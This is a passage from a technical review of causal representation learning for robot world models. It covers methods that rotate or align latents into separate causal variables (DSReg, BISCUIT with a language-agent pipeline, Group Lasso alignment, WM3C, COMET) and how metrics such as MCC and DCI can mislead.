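Suppose one group of pixels responds only to the cup and another only to the knife, each at a rate of 1. With the true variables as latents, the matrix has two entries of 1 and two of 0, which sum to 2. With the 30-degree rotation, the entries have absolute values of 0.87, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.87, and the sum is 2.73. Undoing the rotation lowers the sum, and this requires no labels or decoder. DSReg uses the images only in these small regressions, so it can work on an already trained model.

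Zheng and colleagues prove their theorem for an idealised version that counts the non-zero entries instead of adding up their sizes. They define a variable's dependency footprint as the set of observed quantities it affects in at least some states. The theorem assumes that no two variables have the same footprint, and that the true variables are standard Gaussians that LeJEPA has recovered up to a rotation. The rotation with the fewest non-zero entries then recovers each variable up to order and sign. The theorem also excludes cases in which the effects of two variables on a pixel cancel in every state, as they can if the whole image depends linearly on the variables.

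Footprints can overlap, and one can contain another. Suppose the observations are the brightness of the left and right halves of the image, the cup slides only in the left half, and a dimmable lamp lights both. The cup's footprint has one entry and the lamp's has two, for a total of three. A latent that mixes the two variables affects everything that either of them affects, so two mixed latents have four entries, and preferring fewer entries selects the unmixed latents.

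The general proof extends this argument. Each mixed latent can be paired with one of the variables it contains, with no variable used twice, and replacing the latent with that variable never enlarges its footprint. At least one of the variables involved in the mixing has a footprint that contains no smaller footprint of another. The latent paired with this variable also contains a second variable, which must affect something the first does not unless their footprints are identical. If the footprints differ, replacing that latent makes the count strictly smaller.

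The argument fails if the footprints are identical. Suppose the cup slides across both halves of the image, so that it affects the same two quantities as the lamp. The true variables and every rotation of them then make four entries. In simulations with such a pair, DSReg still found the two latents that held the variables, but it could not separate the variables from each other.

This is a serious restriction for the robot's table. Over a long recording, the cup and the knife may each appear in every part of the image, which gives them the same footprint. The practical version of DSReg might still separate them, because it adds up effects anchor by anchor and the two objects cover different pixels at any one moment, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The two coordinates of a single cup are even harder to separate, because moving it right and moving it forward change largely the same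 pixels. Failing to separate those would matter less, since rotated coordinates of a single object are still easy to read.

### Recovery, editing, control and monitoring

Zheng and colleagues trained encoders on pixels from simulated worlds with Gaussian variables. They compared the latents before and after the DSReg rotation, using MCC to measure how well individual latents matched individual variables.

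| Images | MCC before | MCC after | R² from all latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight coloured parts of varying intensity | 0.625 | 0.958 | 0.918 |
| Eight objects, each moving in its own lane | 0.591 | 0.961 | 0.924 |
| 3DShapes, six factors | 0.640 | 0.921 | 0.861 |

The last column is the same before and after rotation because a rotation loses no information. On the first two sets, DSReg came close to the best rotation the researchers could find using the true variables, even when the encoder had 16 or 32 latents for eight variables. Standard methods that rotate latents without using the images left them mixed. The separate lanes make the footprints distinct by design. 3DShapes is a better test in this respect because the researchers did not build its renderer.

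On dSprites, a set of simple shapes with two position coordinates, MCC reached only 0.60. LeJEPA had not recovered the variables well before the rotation (R² of about 0.53), and a rotation cannot add information that the encoder left out.

Separated latents can be read with fewer labels. Using a handful of labelled images, the researchers picked one latent for each variable and fitted a straight line from the latent to the variable. On the coloured parts, R² rose from −0.08 before the rotation, which is worse than always guessing the average, to 0.88 after it.

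To test editing, the researchers chose goal images in which one factor differed from the start, changed the single latent that differed most between the two, and retrieved the closest recorded image. The edit succeeded if the factor reached its goal and the others did not change. DSReg did better in all three environments: an agent moving between two rooms, Push-T, and a robot arm sliding a puck. But the researchers produced the latents for these tests by applying a random rotation to the true state, so they tested the DSReg rotation without the difficulties of a learned encoder.

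The control test used the same three environments. The researchers fitted a linear model to 64 recorded transitions, predicting each latent from only two inputs. They used the model to choose among recorded sequences of eight actions and ran the chosen sequence in the simulator. DSReg lowered the control error from 0.81 to 0.58 in the two rooms, from 1.45 to 1.10 on Push-T and from 1.24 to 0.85 with the puck. The error fell from 0.63 to 0.52 with encoders trained from pixels in the worlds of coloured parts and objects in lanes.

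To test monitoring, they replaced one factor of the next state with an implausible value and checked whether they could detect the change from the model's prediction error. With pixel-trained encoders, the probability that an altered transition had a larger error than a normal one rose only slightly, from 0.995 to 0.999, because it was already close to 1.

All of these gains depend on limiting the downstream module to a few latents, and DSReg made no difference when the module could use all of them. The limit is reasonable for an engineer who wants to watch one object or correct one movement, but an ordinary planner does not need it. Zheng and colleagues tested DSReg only on simulated or rendered benchmarks, not on a physical robot.

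DSReg's local regressions fail when there are fewer neighbours than latents, so a model with 192 latents, such as the one Maes and colleagues built, would need about 290 neighbouring frames for each anchor. DSReg has run with 8,192 latents on a single graphics card, so computing power is not the obstacle. It's less clear whether the robot's recordings are close enough to the Gaussian world for the first step to work.

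### When the cup can push the knife

LeJEPA's theorem assumes that the variables are independent and that each evolves unaffected by the others. But causal models are needed mainly because variables influence one another, as when a cup knocks a knife aside or a switch turns on a lamp. Klindt and colleagues leave open the case of dependent variables.

LeJEPA can still recover correlated variables linearly in some cases, which answers part of the objection. Suppose the positions of the cup and the knife, c and k, are Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Then (c + k)/√2 and (k − c)/√2 are independent, with variances of 1.9 and 0.1. If both are rescaled to variance 1 and drift at the same rate, the theorem applies to them, and LeJEPA recovers a rotation of the pair. Each position is a weighted sum of the two, so it can be recovered linearly. The result of Zhang and colleagues for linear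 Gaussian dynamics also allows variables to influence one another from one step to the next.

But rescaling stretches the gap between the objects about 4.4 times as much as their midpoint. Distances between latent states no longer match distances on the table, so the planning theorem no longer applies. A planner that minimises squared distance weights an error in the gap 19 times as heavily as an equal error in the midpoint.

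A more basic problem is that DSReg can only rotate uncorrelated latents, which leaves them uncorrelated. The positions it is supposed to return have a correlation of 0.9, so no rotation can produce them. At best, each latent has an average correlation of 0.85 with its own object's position, and it then also has a correlation of 0.53 with the other object's. Zheng and colleagues trained on data in which pairs of factors varied together, and DSReg improved recovery in every setting. That result is compatible with this limit, since latents can become better separated without becoming fully separated.

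Many real influences also violate the Gaussian assumption. For example, the knife moves only when the cup hits it, and the switch has two positions. Neither theorem's guarantee covers the state of a switch.

### Latents from a frozen diffusion model

Another approach allows one variable to influence another over time, but needs extra information about each recording. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick, 2026) starts from a diffusion model, which generates video frames by removing noise in small steps. The model is trained and frozen, then its steps are run backwards to turn each frame into a diffusion latent. A small network learns to map these diffusion latents to a short list of new latents. It is trained with the contrastive nonlinear ICA methods described earlier, using the time or the control command as the extra information.

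The guarantees of those methods still hold when the diffusion model is frozen, provided that two different states never produce the same diffusion latent. The diffusion model is then one more unknown mixing function, so the existing theorems apply to its output, with the same conditions and the same remaining ambiguity. Freezing the model also preserves its ability to generate video.

Sandilya and colleagues tested this on simulations of a falling body, a robot, and a small two-legged robot called Microduck. The table compares the version based on time-contrastive learning with iVAE.

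| Simulated system | MCC, diffusion latents | MCC, iVAE | R² from all latents, either method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling body | 0.694 | 0.714 | 0.998 |
| Robot | 0.679 | 0.678 | 1.000 |
| Microduck | 0.628 | 0.626 | 1.000 |

Together, the latents contain nearly all the information about the state, but individual latents match individual variables only moderately well. Some of this shortfall may come from the measure, which uses ordinary correlation and so gives a lower score to a latent that tracks one variable nonlinearly. Sandilya and colleagues interpret the shortfall as a lack of one-to-one correspondence between latents and variables. The diffusion model also did not clearly separate the variables better than iVAE, and they do not claim that it should. Its advantage is that people who already have a diffusion model can keep using it.

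They recovered the falling body's causal graph between consecutive frames without error. To do this, they first aligned the latents with the known state variables and used the true number of causes of each variable, so the result is only weak evidence of how readable the latents were before alignment.

The command test is closer to how an engineer would use a world model. The researchers started from matched simulator states, ordered Microduck to walk backwards or sideways, and compared the simulated response with a prediction made from the latents. The backward prediction had the right direction and trend but was too weak. The sideways prediction followed the simulator more closely but also understated the immediate response.

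### Sorting latents by control and reward

CausalDreamer, by Jha and colleagues, also builds on a frozen model, but it aims for something coarser than single variables. It takes the tokenizer's latent from a model like Dreamer 4 and re-encodes it into four groups:

| | Relevant to reward | Irrelevant to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | A cup the robot has to move | A spoon it can push but does not need |
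| Uncontrollable | A person's hand reaching for the cup | A patch of sunlight |

Only the networks that produce the two controllable groups receive the robot's action. A small reward predictor takes only the two reward-relevant groups as input, and all four groups together must be enough to reconstruct the tokenizer's latent. The researchers then fine-tune the original dynamics model to predict the new groups.

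Jha and colleagues scored planning on a scale where random actions get 0 and an expert gets 1. On ten tasks from the training data, CausalDreamer averaged 0.199 and the original model 0.175. The original model scored 0.167 when given the same amount of extra training as CausalDreamer, though in half as many trials, which suggests the gain did not come from extra training alone. On six altered versions of these tasks, CausalDreamer averaged 0.307 and the original 0.246. CausalDreamer did better than the original when the background or the object had changed, but worse in all three tasks with a new maze layout. In four entirely new environments, neither model was meaningfully better than random. Both models scored far below the expert, and Jha and colleagues report no significance tests.

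The best evidence about the latents comes from an experiment that changed only the background of a scene. In the two tasks tested, 79% and 74% of the resulting change fell in the groups meant to be irrelevant to reward, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding parts of the original latent.

They did not test whether the controllable groups hold what the robot can control. The networks for those groups receive the action as an input, so the groups could store the action itself instead of what it moved. The training also does not penalise reward-relevant information that ends up in the other groups. Each group contains 1,024 numbers. If the robot's task involves both the cup and the knife, both belong in the same group, and an engineer who wants the cup's position still has to find it among those numbers.

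## Attaching human-readable names to the recovered variables

Suppose BISCUIT has worked perfectly on the robot's recordings, and each of ten latents holds one of the ten numbers that describe the table. The engineer still can't tell which latent is the cup's position. BISCUIT's guarantee doesn't fix the order of the variables, and each latent may be a one-to-one transformation of the true number. A value of 1.3 in the cup's latent could mean that the cup is 1.3 units to the right of the middle, 1.3 units to the left, or somewhere else on a curved scale. A second training run could fit the recordings equally well with the cup's position in a different latent and its sign reversed. Ten variables have 3,628,800 possible orders, and each variable can have either sign, so there are about 3.7 billion ways to interpret the list, not counting differences in units.

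The names therefore have to come from outside the recordings. Usually somebody measures the variables' true values in some of the images, and the engineer fits a mapping from latents to named variables. The mapping must specify which latent goes with which name and how to convert the latent's value into centimetres or "on" and "off".

### From an image and a sentence to another sentence

*Language Agents Meet Causality* (Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues, ICLR 2025) builds a world model on top of BISCUIT that a language model can consult in plain English. The world model takes an image and a sentence about an action, and returns a description of the next state. The figures below come from the October 2024 preprint.

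One of their two test environments is GridWorld, a simulated grid of 8 by 8 cells with cars, boulders and traffic lights. At each step, a car facing a green light moves forward one cell if nothing is in the way. A prediction takes five steps:

1. An autoencoder compresses the image to 40 numbers, and a normalizing flow rearranges them into latents, as in BISCUIT.
2. A frozen, pretrained text encoder and a small trained network turn the action sentence, such as "You changed the state of the cyan traffic light", into numbers. These replace the click coordinates that BISCUIT used as its record of the action.
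3. BISCUIT's transition model predicts the next latents.
4. The causal mapper converts those latents into named variables, such as the colour of the cyan light and the coordinates of the red car.
5. A set of fixed rules writes a sentence for each variable. In an example on Gkountouras and colleagues' conference poster, one reads "The cyan traffic light is showing a green signal."

With Lᵗ for the action sentence, the steps are

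zᵗ = flow(enc(imageᵗ))

zᵗ⁺¹ ~ p(zᵗ⁺¹ | zᵗ, text(Lᵗ))

descriptionᵗ⁺¹ = rules(mapper(zᵗ⁺¹))

In a rollout, the model repeats only the second line, so an error in the mapper's output makes one description wrong but doesn't affect later predictions. Gkountouras and colleagues chose fixed rules over a language model to keep the descriptions consistent. Fixed rules also can't invent details, so a false description must come from an error in the latents or the mapper.

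### The two stages of the causal mapper

Only the mapper needs labels. Gkountouras and colleagues fit it after the rest of the model, using images for which they know the true values of the causal variables.

The first stage finds the latents relevant to each named variable. For each latent in turn, the procedure sets all the others to zero, and a single network predicts every named variable from the remaining latent and an input identifying which latent it is. The procedure then correlates the predictions with the true values across the labelled images, and keeps the latent for each variable where the correlation is above 0.1.

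The second stage trains a separate network for each variable, using only the latents that the first stage kept for that variable. For example, the first stage might keep latents 1, 5 and 7 for the state of a cabinet, and the second would train a network to turn the values of those three latents into "open" or "closed". The last layer of each network depends on whether the variable is a category, a number or an angle.

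The mapper's second stage can combine latents, so it can separate variables that the latents mix. With the 30-degree rotation from earlier, both latents pass the threshold for the cup's position, and the second stage can learn to undo the rotation. Accurate descriptions, like accurate probes, are therefore weak evidence that the latents are separate.

The threshold of 0.1 is low, since a correlation of that size accounts for only 1% of a variable's variance. With few labels, irrelevant latents will pass it by chance. If the correlations are computed on n labelled images, the correlation for an irrelevant latent has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√n. With 100 images, the standard deviation is 0.1, so each irrelevant latent has about a 16% chance of passing. If one of GridWorld's 40 latents holds the variable, about six of the other 39 would also pass. With 1,000 images,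 the chance for each falls below 0.1%. Gkountouras and colleagues call their labelled set small but don't give its size. An engineer with only 100 labelled images would probably do better with a higher threshold.

The first stage can also miss a variable that depends on several latents together. For example, whether the cup and the knife are on the same side of the table depends on both positions. If the positions are independent and each object is equally likely to be on either side, neither position alone helps predict the answer. It is better to name the two positions first and then compute such a variable from them.

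### How accurate the predictions were

Gkountouras and colleagues first scored the latents without the mapper by matching each true variable in GridWorld to one latent and computing R². They trained the model with different numbers of images and three ways of recording the action.

| Training images | Click coordinates | Sentences | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.392 | 0.374 | 0.392 |
| 7,000 | 0.424 | 0.399 | 0.460 |
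| 10,000 | 0.457 | 0.470 | 0.461 |
| 15,000 | 0.548 | 0.603 | 0.539 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.991 |

Recording actions as sentences worked slightly worse than recording them as coordinates with the smallest training sets and better from 10,000 images upward, but the difference vanished with a million. The number of images mattered much more than how actions were recorded. These images need only a record of the action, not measurements of the variables, so they are separate from the mapper's labels. With 3,000 images, the latents are still badly mixed, so a mapper would have to combine many latents and would need more labels.

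The next test used the model trained on a million images and included the mapper. Given a starting image and a sequence of actions, the model had to predict the final state. For comparison, Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, predicted each next state from a text description of the current one and two worked examples of the same action. The second environment was a simulated kitchen like the one used to test BISCUIT. The "compounded" column gives the accuracy we would expect if errors were independent and permanent, which is the one-step accuracy raised to the power of the number of steps.

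| Environment | Steps | Causal world model | Compounded | Llama 3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld | 1 | 0.954 | | 0.391 |
| GridWorld | 2 | 0.922 | 0.910 | 0.220 |
| GridWorld | 4 | 0.829 | 0.828 | 0.085 |
| GridWorld | 6 | 0.797 | 0.754 | 0.045 |
| GridWorld | 8 | 0.758 | 0.686 | 0.005 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0.824 | | 0.482 |
| Kitchen | 2 | 0.680 | 0.679 | 0.285 |
| Kitchen | 4 | 0.630 | 0.461 | 0.110 |

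Simple compounding predicts the accuracy of short rollouts almost exactly but underestimates that of longer ones. One likely reason is that the score depends only on the final state, so an error that a later action undoes doesn't count. Another is that errors probably cluster in sequences with several hard actions, which fail early, while sequences of easy actions can stay correct throughout.

The scoring was also lenient in two ways. In GridWorld it ignored the boulder's position, because a push moves the boulder in a random direction. That is a fair reason not to require an exact prediction, but it also means the scores would not reveal whether the mapper had misread the boulder's initial position. In the kitchen, the scoring replaced the coordinates of movable objects with categories such as "on the counter" and "in the microwave", so an accuracy of 0.824 does not rule out errors of several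 centimetres in the position of an object such as an egg.

The kitchen results vary widely by action:

| Action | Causal world model | Llama 3 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.962 | 0.710 |
| Switch an appliance on or off | 0.957 | 0.466 |
| Open or close something | 0.926 | 0.339 |
| Put an object down | 0.506 | 0.100 |
| Pick an object up | 0.431 | 0.692 |

The language model did better alone at picking things up. Gkountouras and colleagues suggest two causes. Their model treats an object's three coordinates as independent although they change together, and its mask records only whether an action affected a variable, which is not enough to describe a movement through space. They could have built in knowledge of three-dimensional positions but wanted to keep the method general. BISCUIT's trouble separating the egg from the plate may also have contributed, since those are the two objects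 that can be picked up.

The comparison with Llama 3 is uneven. The causal model learned from a very large number of steps in the same environment, while the language model saw a few examples and was small even by 2024 standards. We can tell from the gap that such a language model gains a lot from a world model, but not how well a stronger language model would have done with the same recordings.

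For planning, Llama 3 proposed actions, the causal world model predicted their results, and Llama 3 then identified the promising results. In the kitchen, this solved 58% of two-step problems and 44% of four-step problems, compared with 25% and 11% when Llama 3 also made the predictions. In GridWorld, where the planner could only switch one of three traffic lights or wait, the success rate fell from 95% for two steps to 42% for eight, compared with 20% and 6% when Llama 3 also made the predictions. The eight-step success rate is well below the eight-step prediction accuracy of 75.8% because good predictions don't help if Llama 3 never proposes the right actions or fails to identify a good result.

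### Finding the right latent with a guarantee

How many labels does a mapping need? Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, answer this for latents that another method has already separated. Each named variable Cᵢ then depends on a single latent:

Cᵢ = Tᵢ(z_π(i))

Here π(i) is the index of the latent that holds the variable, and Tᵢ converts its value. The whole mapping is called an alignment map. If we knew π, finding each Tᵢ would be an ordinary regression. The difficulty is finding π from a few labelled examples without moving anything in the scene.

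Their estimator describes each latent zⱼ by p features φ(zⱼ). For a straight-line conversion, the latent itself is enough (p = 1), while a curved one needs several features, such as the pieces of a spline. For each named variable, the estimator then solves

minimise (1/n) Σ (Cᵢ − Σⱼ φ(zⱼ)·βⱼ)² + λ√p Σⱼ ‖βⱼ‖

where the first sum runs over the n labelled examples, and ‖βⱼ‖ is the length of the list of p coefficients for latent j. The second term is a penalty called the Group Lasso. It tends to set all the coefficients of an unneeded latent to exactly zero, so most latents drop out and the one with the longest coefficients is the natural match.

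Two variables can match the same latent. Suppose the fit for the cup has coefficients of length 0.8 for latent 1 and 0.3 for latent 2, while the fit for the knife has 0.6 and 0.5. Latent 1 has the longer coefficients in both fits, so the estimator compares the total lengths of complete assignments. Giving latent 1 to the cup and latent 2 to the knife totals 1.3, and the reverse totals 0.9, so the estimator chooses the first assignment.

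Fokkema and colleagues prove that the estimator finds every match, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of labelled examples is at least

n = 64c²σ² (p + √(8p log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ)) ÷ E²

where d is the number of variables, σ is the noise in the relation between latents and labels, and E is the largest acceptable error in the coefficients, which must be less than half the length of the true ones. The constant c is 1 + 24/(7(a − 1)), and a > 1 comes from a condition on correlation. For any two latents, corresponding features may have a correlation of at most 1/(14a), and all other pairs of features at most 1/(14ap).

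For the robot's table, the formula gives about 2,500 labelled images, assuming ten variables, one feature per latent, true coefficients of length 1, noise of 0.1, a 5% risk of failure and a = 2. With a hundred variables it gives about 3,500, because the requirement grows only logarithmically with the number of variables. Doubling the noise quadruples the number of images needed.

The condition on correlation is harder to meet. With a = 2, no two latents may have a correlation above 0.036. If a cup and a knife usually lie together, their positions are correlated far more strongly than this, and even independent latents can exceed the limit by chance. In 2,500 random images, the correlation between two independent latents is typically around 0.02, so about three of the 45 pairs would exceed the limit.

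But the condition concerns only the latents of the labelled images, which an engineer can compute before any image is labelled. She can pick a set of images across which the latents are nearly uncorrelated and have only those labelled. The theorem still applies, because it takes the latents as given and treats only the noise as random. Picking images does not help if the knife is beside the cup in every recording.

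Fokkema and colleagues also give a kernel-based version, which can fit almost any nonlinear conversion. They prove only that its matches become correct as the number of labels grows without limit, so their result can't be used to work out how many labels to collect.

In practice the estimator needed fewer labels and tolerated stronger correlations than the theorem suggests. The table shows the percentage of variables that the linear version matched to the wrong latent, followed by the R² of its predictions. The first two rows use a simulated time series with ten variables, and the last two use rendered images of objects in changing positions and lighting. DMS-VAE is a method that favours sparse transition rules. Each label covers all the variables in one example, so 100 labels for ten variables mean 1,000 measurements.

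| Latents from | Wrong, 10 labels | Wrong, 20 labels | Wrong, 100 labels | Wrong, 1,000 labels | R², 100 labels | R², 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series, DMS-VAE | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Time series, iVAE | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Images, CITRIS | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Images, iVAE | 45% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0.43 | 0.48 |

The quality of the latents mattered more than the number of labels. Twenty labels were enough for DMS-VAE's latents, while iVAE's latents for the same kind of data needed more than a thousand. Even with 10,000 labels and every match correct, the linear mapping of iVAE's latents explained only 28% of the variance in the time-series variables. An engineer could therefore give a latent the right name and still learn little about the variable from it. ("Correct" is also a relative term here. For the time series,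 the reference matches came from correlations on the test data, so a latent that mixes several variables still counts as the right match for one of them.)

Fokkema and colleagues compared their Group Lasso estimator with a neural network that predicts every variable from each latent alone, much like the first stage of the causal mapper. On the images with CITRIS latents, 11% of the network's matches were wrong with 20 labels, against 34% of the estimator's. With 10,000 labels, the network's R² was 0.65, against 0.44 for the linear estimator and 0.55 for the version with splines. The network took about 100 times as much computing time, but this matters little for ten variables and a few hundred labels. At that scale, the main reasons to choose the Group Lasso are its guarantee and its simple formula for each variable.

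### Names from instructions and equations

Words can also enter before the latents exist. Wang and Huang (2025), in *Modeling Unseen Environments with Language-Guided Composable Causal Components in Reinforcement Learning*, present WM3C, a world model based on the third version of Dreamer that learns from tasks with short instructions such as "push ball". It splits each instruction into components, here a verb and an object, and gives each component its own block of latents. With lᵢ for the word in position i, the block cᵢ follows

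cᵢᵗ ~ p(cᵢᵗ | lᵢ, sᵗ⁻¹, aᵗ⁻¹)

where s is the whole latent state and a the action. The object's block can respond to the previous state, the action and the object word, but not directly to the verb. Training adds a term that increases the information each block shares with its own word and reduces what it shares with the others, because the effect of a word on the latents can be too weak to separate the blocks unaided.

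Wang and Huang prove that each block recovers the right group of variables, up to an invertible transformation within the group. A block of n latents needs n + 1 words that affect the latents in sufficiently different ways, so five objects are enough for a block of four. The theorem also assumes that the latents are independent of one another given the word, the previous state and the action.

WM3C names each block of latent variables without requiring measurements from images, but the names are coarse. The block for "cup" may hold the cup's position, angle and speed in any mixture, and telling them apart would require labels. In the formal model, every latent belongs to some word's block, so an object that the instructions never mention, such as a lamp, has no natural place. Wang and Huang report better performance than earlier methods on simulated data and on Meta-World robot manipulation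 tasks, but task performance does not show whether the cup's block contains only information about the cup.

*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) presents COMET, which uses a language model to name the variables. COMET works on Atari games and starts from the emulator's memory, not from learned latents. An object detector first finds the objects in each frame, such as the ball and paddles in Pong. Symbolic regression, which searches for short equations that fit the data, then links each object's properties to memory cells. In Pong, it might find that the ball's height equals cell i minus 14, and that cell i changes at every step by the value of cell j. COMET gives these equations to GPT-4o, which correctly labels cell j as the ball's vertical velocity.

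With about 8,000 steps of human play per game, COMET found the memory cells for the visible properties in both Pong and Freeway, but it also made mistakes. The opposing paddle in Pong is programmed to follow the ball, so the two nearly always move at the same speed. The regression therefore produced a simple equation in which the ball's speed moves the paddle, instead of the more complicated true rule. In Freeway, COMET used a memory cell that happens to stay at −1 during play instead of the constant −1. A language model that names variables from such equations can give a plausible name to the wrong variable.

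Dillies and colleagues checked the variables by changing them directly. For example, when they set the ball's horizontal speed to zero, the ball moved straight up or down. They propose building such interventions into COMET, which would expose both mistakes. They also suggest using the language model's common sense to choose the better rule, but that would be less reliable because the simple rule for the paddle is quite sensible.

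COMET's approach does not transfer easily to a robot with a camera, whose environment has no memory cells to read. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) notes a similar limit for world models written as small programs, which need symbolic inputs and have so far worked only in games and symbolic tasks. (It also discusses a different system called COMET, which learns a library of modules for objects.)

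The action sentences in the pipeline of Gkountouras and colleagues could be used to name learned latents with less labelling. If the mask for one latent switches on mainly after sentences about the cyan traffic light, that latent probably holds the light's colour. This extends the suggestion by Lippe and colleagues to compare masks with a few labels of what the robot touched. This method would not reveal which values mean red and which mean green, and a sentence about an action that moves two things would not show which latent belongs to which thing. Gkountouras and colleagues did not try it, and they list methods that need no labelled variables as future work.

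### Choosing a method by the number of labels

The figures in this table for ten or more labels come from two image experiments by Fokkema and colleagues. Other latents could need far fewer or far more labels.

| Labelled images | What to use | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| None | Action sentences, or WM3C if the tasks come with instructions | Names for objects or blocks, usually without direction or units |
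| 10 to 20 | Linear Group Lasso, or a small network for each latent | 11% to 49% of names wrong; values not usable |
| About 100 | Either of the same methods | 0% to 3% of names wrong; R² of 0.38 to 0.62 |
| 1,000 or more | A neural mapping, such as the causal mapper | Names right; R² of 0.59 to 0.74 for the neural network |

These figures are all for images that nobody arranged for naming the variables, and an engineer who still has the robot can manage with far fewer. For ten separated latents, she needs 11 photographs: one of the table as it stands, and one for each variable after changing only that variable by a known amount. The latent that changes gets the variable's name. The direction of the change gives the sign, and its size gives the scale if the conversion is linear. If it is nonlinear, that variable needs a few more photographs. Some variables take care to change alone. For example,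 flipping the switch also lights the lamp, so she unplugs the lamp before photographing the flipped switch, then plugs it back in for the lamp's own photograph.

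## Measuring whether each latent holds one causal variable

The 11 photographs show the engineer which latent changes when she moves the cup from one place, but not whether the knife affects that latent elsewhere on the table. To find out, she needs many images with known variable values and a score that falls when latents mix variables. Researchers use several such scores, and the same latents can get 0.98 on one and 0.08 on another.

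### Four scores for the same two latents

Let c and k again be the positions of the cup and the knife, each with a variance of 1. One model has learned separated latents, z₁ = c and z₂ = k. In another, each latent also contains half of the other object's position:

z₁ = c + 0.5k

z₂ = 0.5c + k

The simplest score is the R² of a linear probe for each variable Sᵢ:

R²ᵢ = 1 − (mean squared error for Sᵢ) ÷ (variance of Sᵢ)

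The probe's score on unseen images is 1 for both models, because c equals exactly 1.33z₁ − 0.67z₂ even when the latents are mixed. A high score shows that a variable can be recovered linearly from the latents, but not that each latent holds only one variable.

MCC compares single latents with single variables. For N variables it is

MCC = (1/N) max_π Σᵢ |corr(Sᵢ, z_π(i))|

where π runs over all one-to-one matchings of variables to latents. Rank correlation can replace ordinary correlation if the latents follow the variables along a curve. If the two positions are independent, the mixed latents have an MCC of 0.89.

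Each entry in the R² matrix is the R² from predicting one variable from one latent alone. With each variable and its matching latent placed on the diagonal, separated latents for independent variables give ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The mixed latents give 0.80 on the diagonal and 0.20 off it. The matrix also shows which variables share a latent, which can't be seen from an average.

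DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It starts from a probe that predicts all K variables from all L latents, and asks how much each latent matters to each prediction. With rⱼᵢ for the importance of latent j in predicting variable i,

Dⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ pⱼᵢ log_K pⱼᵢ, where pⱼᵢ = rⱼᵢ ÷ (latent j's total importance)

Cᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ qⱼᵢ log_L qⱼᵢ, where qⱼᵢ = rⱼᵢ ÷ (total importance for variable i)

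Dⱼ is 1 if latent j matters for only one variable, and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. Cᵢ is 1 if a single latent is enough to predict variable i. Informativeness is the probe's accuracy. The overall D averages Dⱼ over latents, weighted by importance, and C averages Cᵢ over variables. In the mixed example, the weights of 1.33 and 0.67 give importances of two thirds and one third, so D and C are both 0.08.

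*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) proves that each latent is one variable, up to order and sign, if D, C and informativeness are all 1, the probe is linear, and there are as many latents as variables (once all have the same variance). With a nonlinear probe, each latent may also be a transformation of its variable, and the proof additionally requires a latent's importance to be zero exactly when the probe ignores it.

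### When correlation looks like mixing

Suppose the operator tends to lay the knife near the cup, so that their standardized positions, k and c, have a correlation of 0.8. Then k = 0.8c + e, where e is independent of c and has a variance of 0.36. A perfectly separated latent for the cup therefore predicts the knife's position with an R² of 0.8² = 0.64. This large off-diagonal entry comes from the operator's habits rather than a flaw in the encoder.

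| Latents | Correlation of positions | Linear probe R² | MCC | R² with own object | R² with other object | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Separated | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Mixed | 0.8 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.08 |

The mixed latents are the same in both of the last two rows, but their MCC rises from 0.89 to 0.98. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, derive the general formula. If each latent contains a share ε of the other variable and the variables have a correlation of ρ, then for the pair

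MCC = (1 + ερ) ÷ √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

For any ε below 1, this approaches 1 as ρ approaches 1 or −1. (Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, say that mixed latents of this kind would get an MCC of exactly 1, but the formula gives that only in the limit.)

The best remedy is to score the latents on data without the correlation. *CITRIS* (2022) uses a test set with independently sampled variables, although the variables in its training videos were strongly dependent. On rendered scenes of a teapot, CITRIS averaged 0.98 on the diagonal, and the largest entries off the diagonal averaged 0.01. A version of iVAE with 32 latents had 0.78 and 0.21, and correlated variables can't explain the 0.21.

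### When a flexible probe hides mixing

Eastwood and colleagues made artificial latents by almost evenly mixing the seven true factors behind a set of robot-arm images. Neural-network probes recovered the factors from these latents with an informativeness of 1.0, although disentanglement (D) was only 0.13 and completeness (C) 0.22. The probes also scored 0.99 on the raw pixels. High accuracy from a flexible probe therefore doesn't, on its own, show that the encoder separated the variables, or even that it did anything useful.

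Eastwood and colleagues propose a further score, explicitness, to account for how much the results depend on the probe's capacity. They train probes of increasing capacity and measure how soon the error stops falling. Explicitness is 1 if the simplest probe does as well as the best one. With neural-network probes, the simplest of which is linear, the raw pixels scored 0.82 and the evenly mixed latents 1.0. Measured this way, explicitness detects when information is hard to extract, but it does not detect linear mixing. With random forests, which split on one latent at a time, the same mixed latents scored only 0.72.

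Explicitness was still the best predictor of performance on other tasks. Across 30 learned representations, it correlated at 0.96 with the accuracy of linear probes on 14 new tasks, while D and C correlated much more weakly. Half of the tasks were to predict weighted sums of the factors, for which separate latents have no advantage. This agrees with the earlier finding that rotated latents can be good enough for planning.

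### Other ways to get a misleading score

MCC is still the usual choice. Joshi and colleagues found 62 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning, of which 25 relied mostly on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses MCC to measure recovery of single variables and R² to measure recovery of groups.

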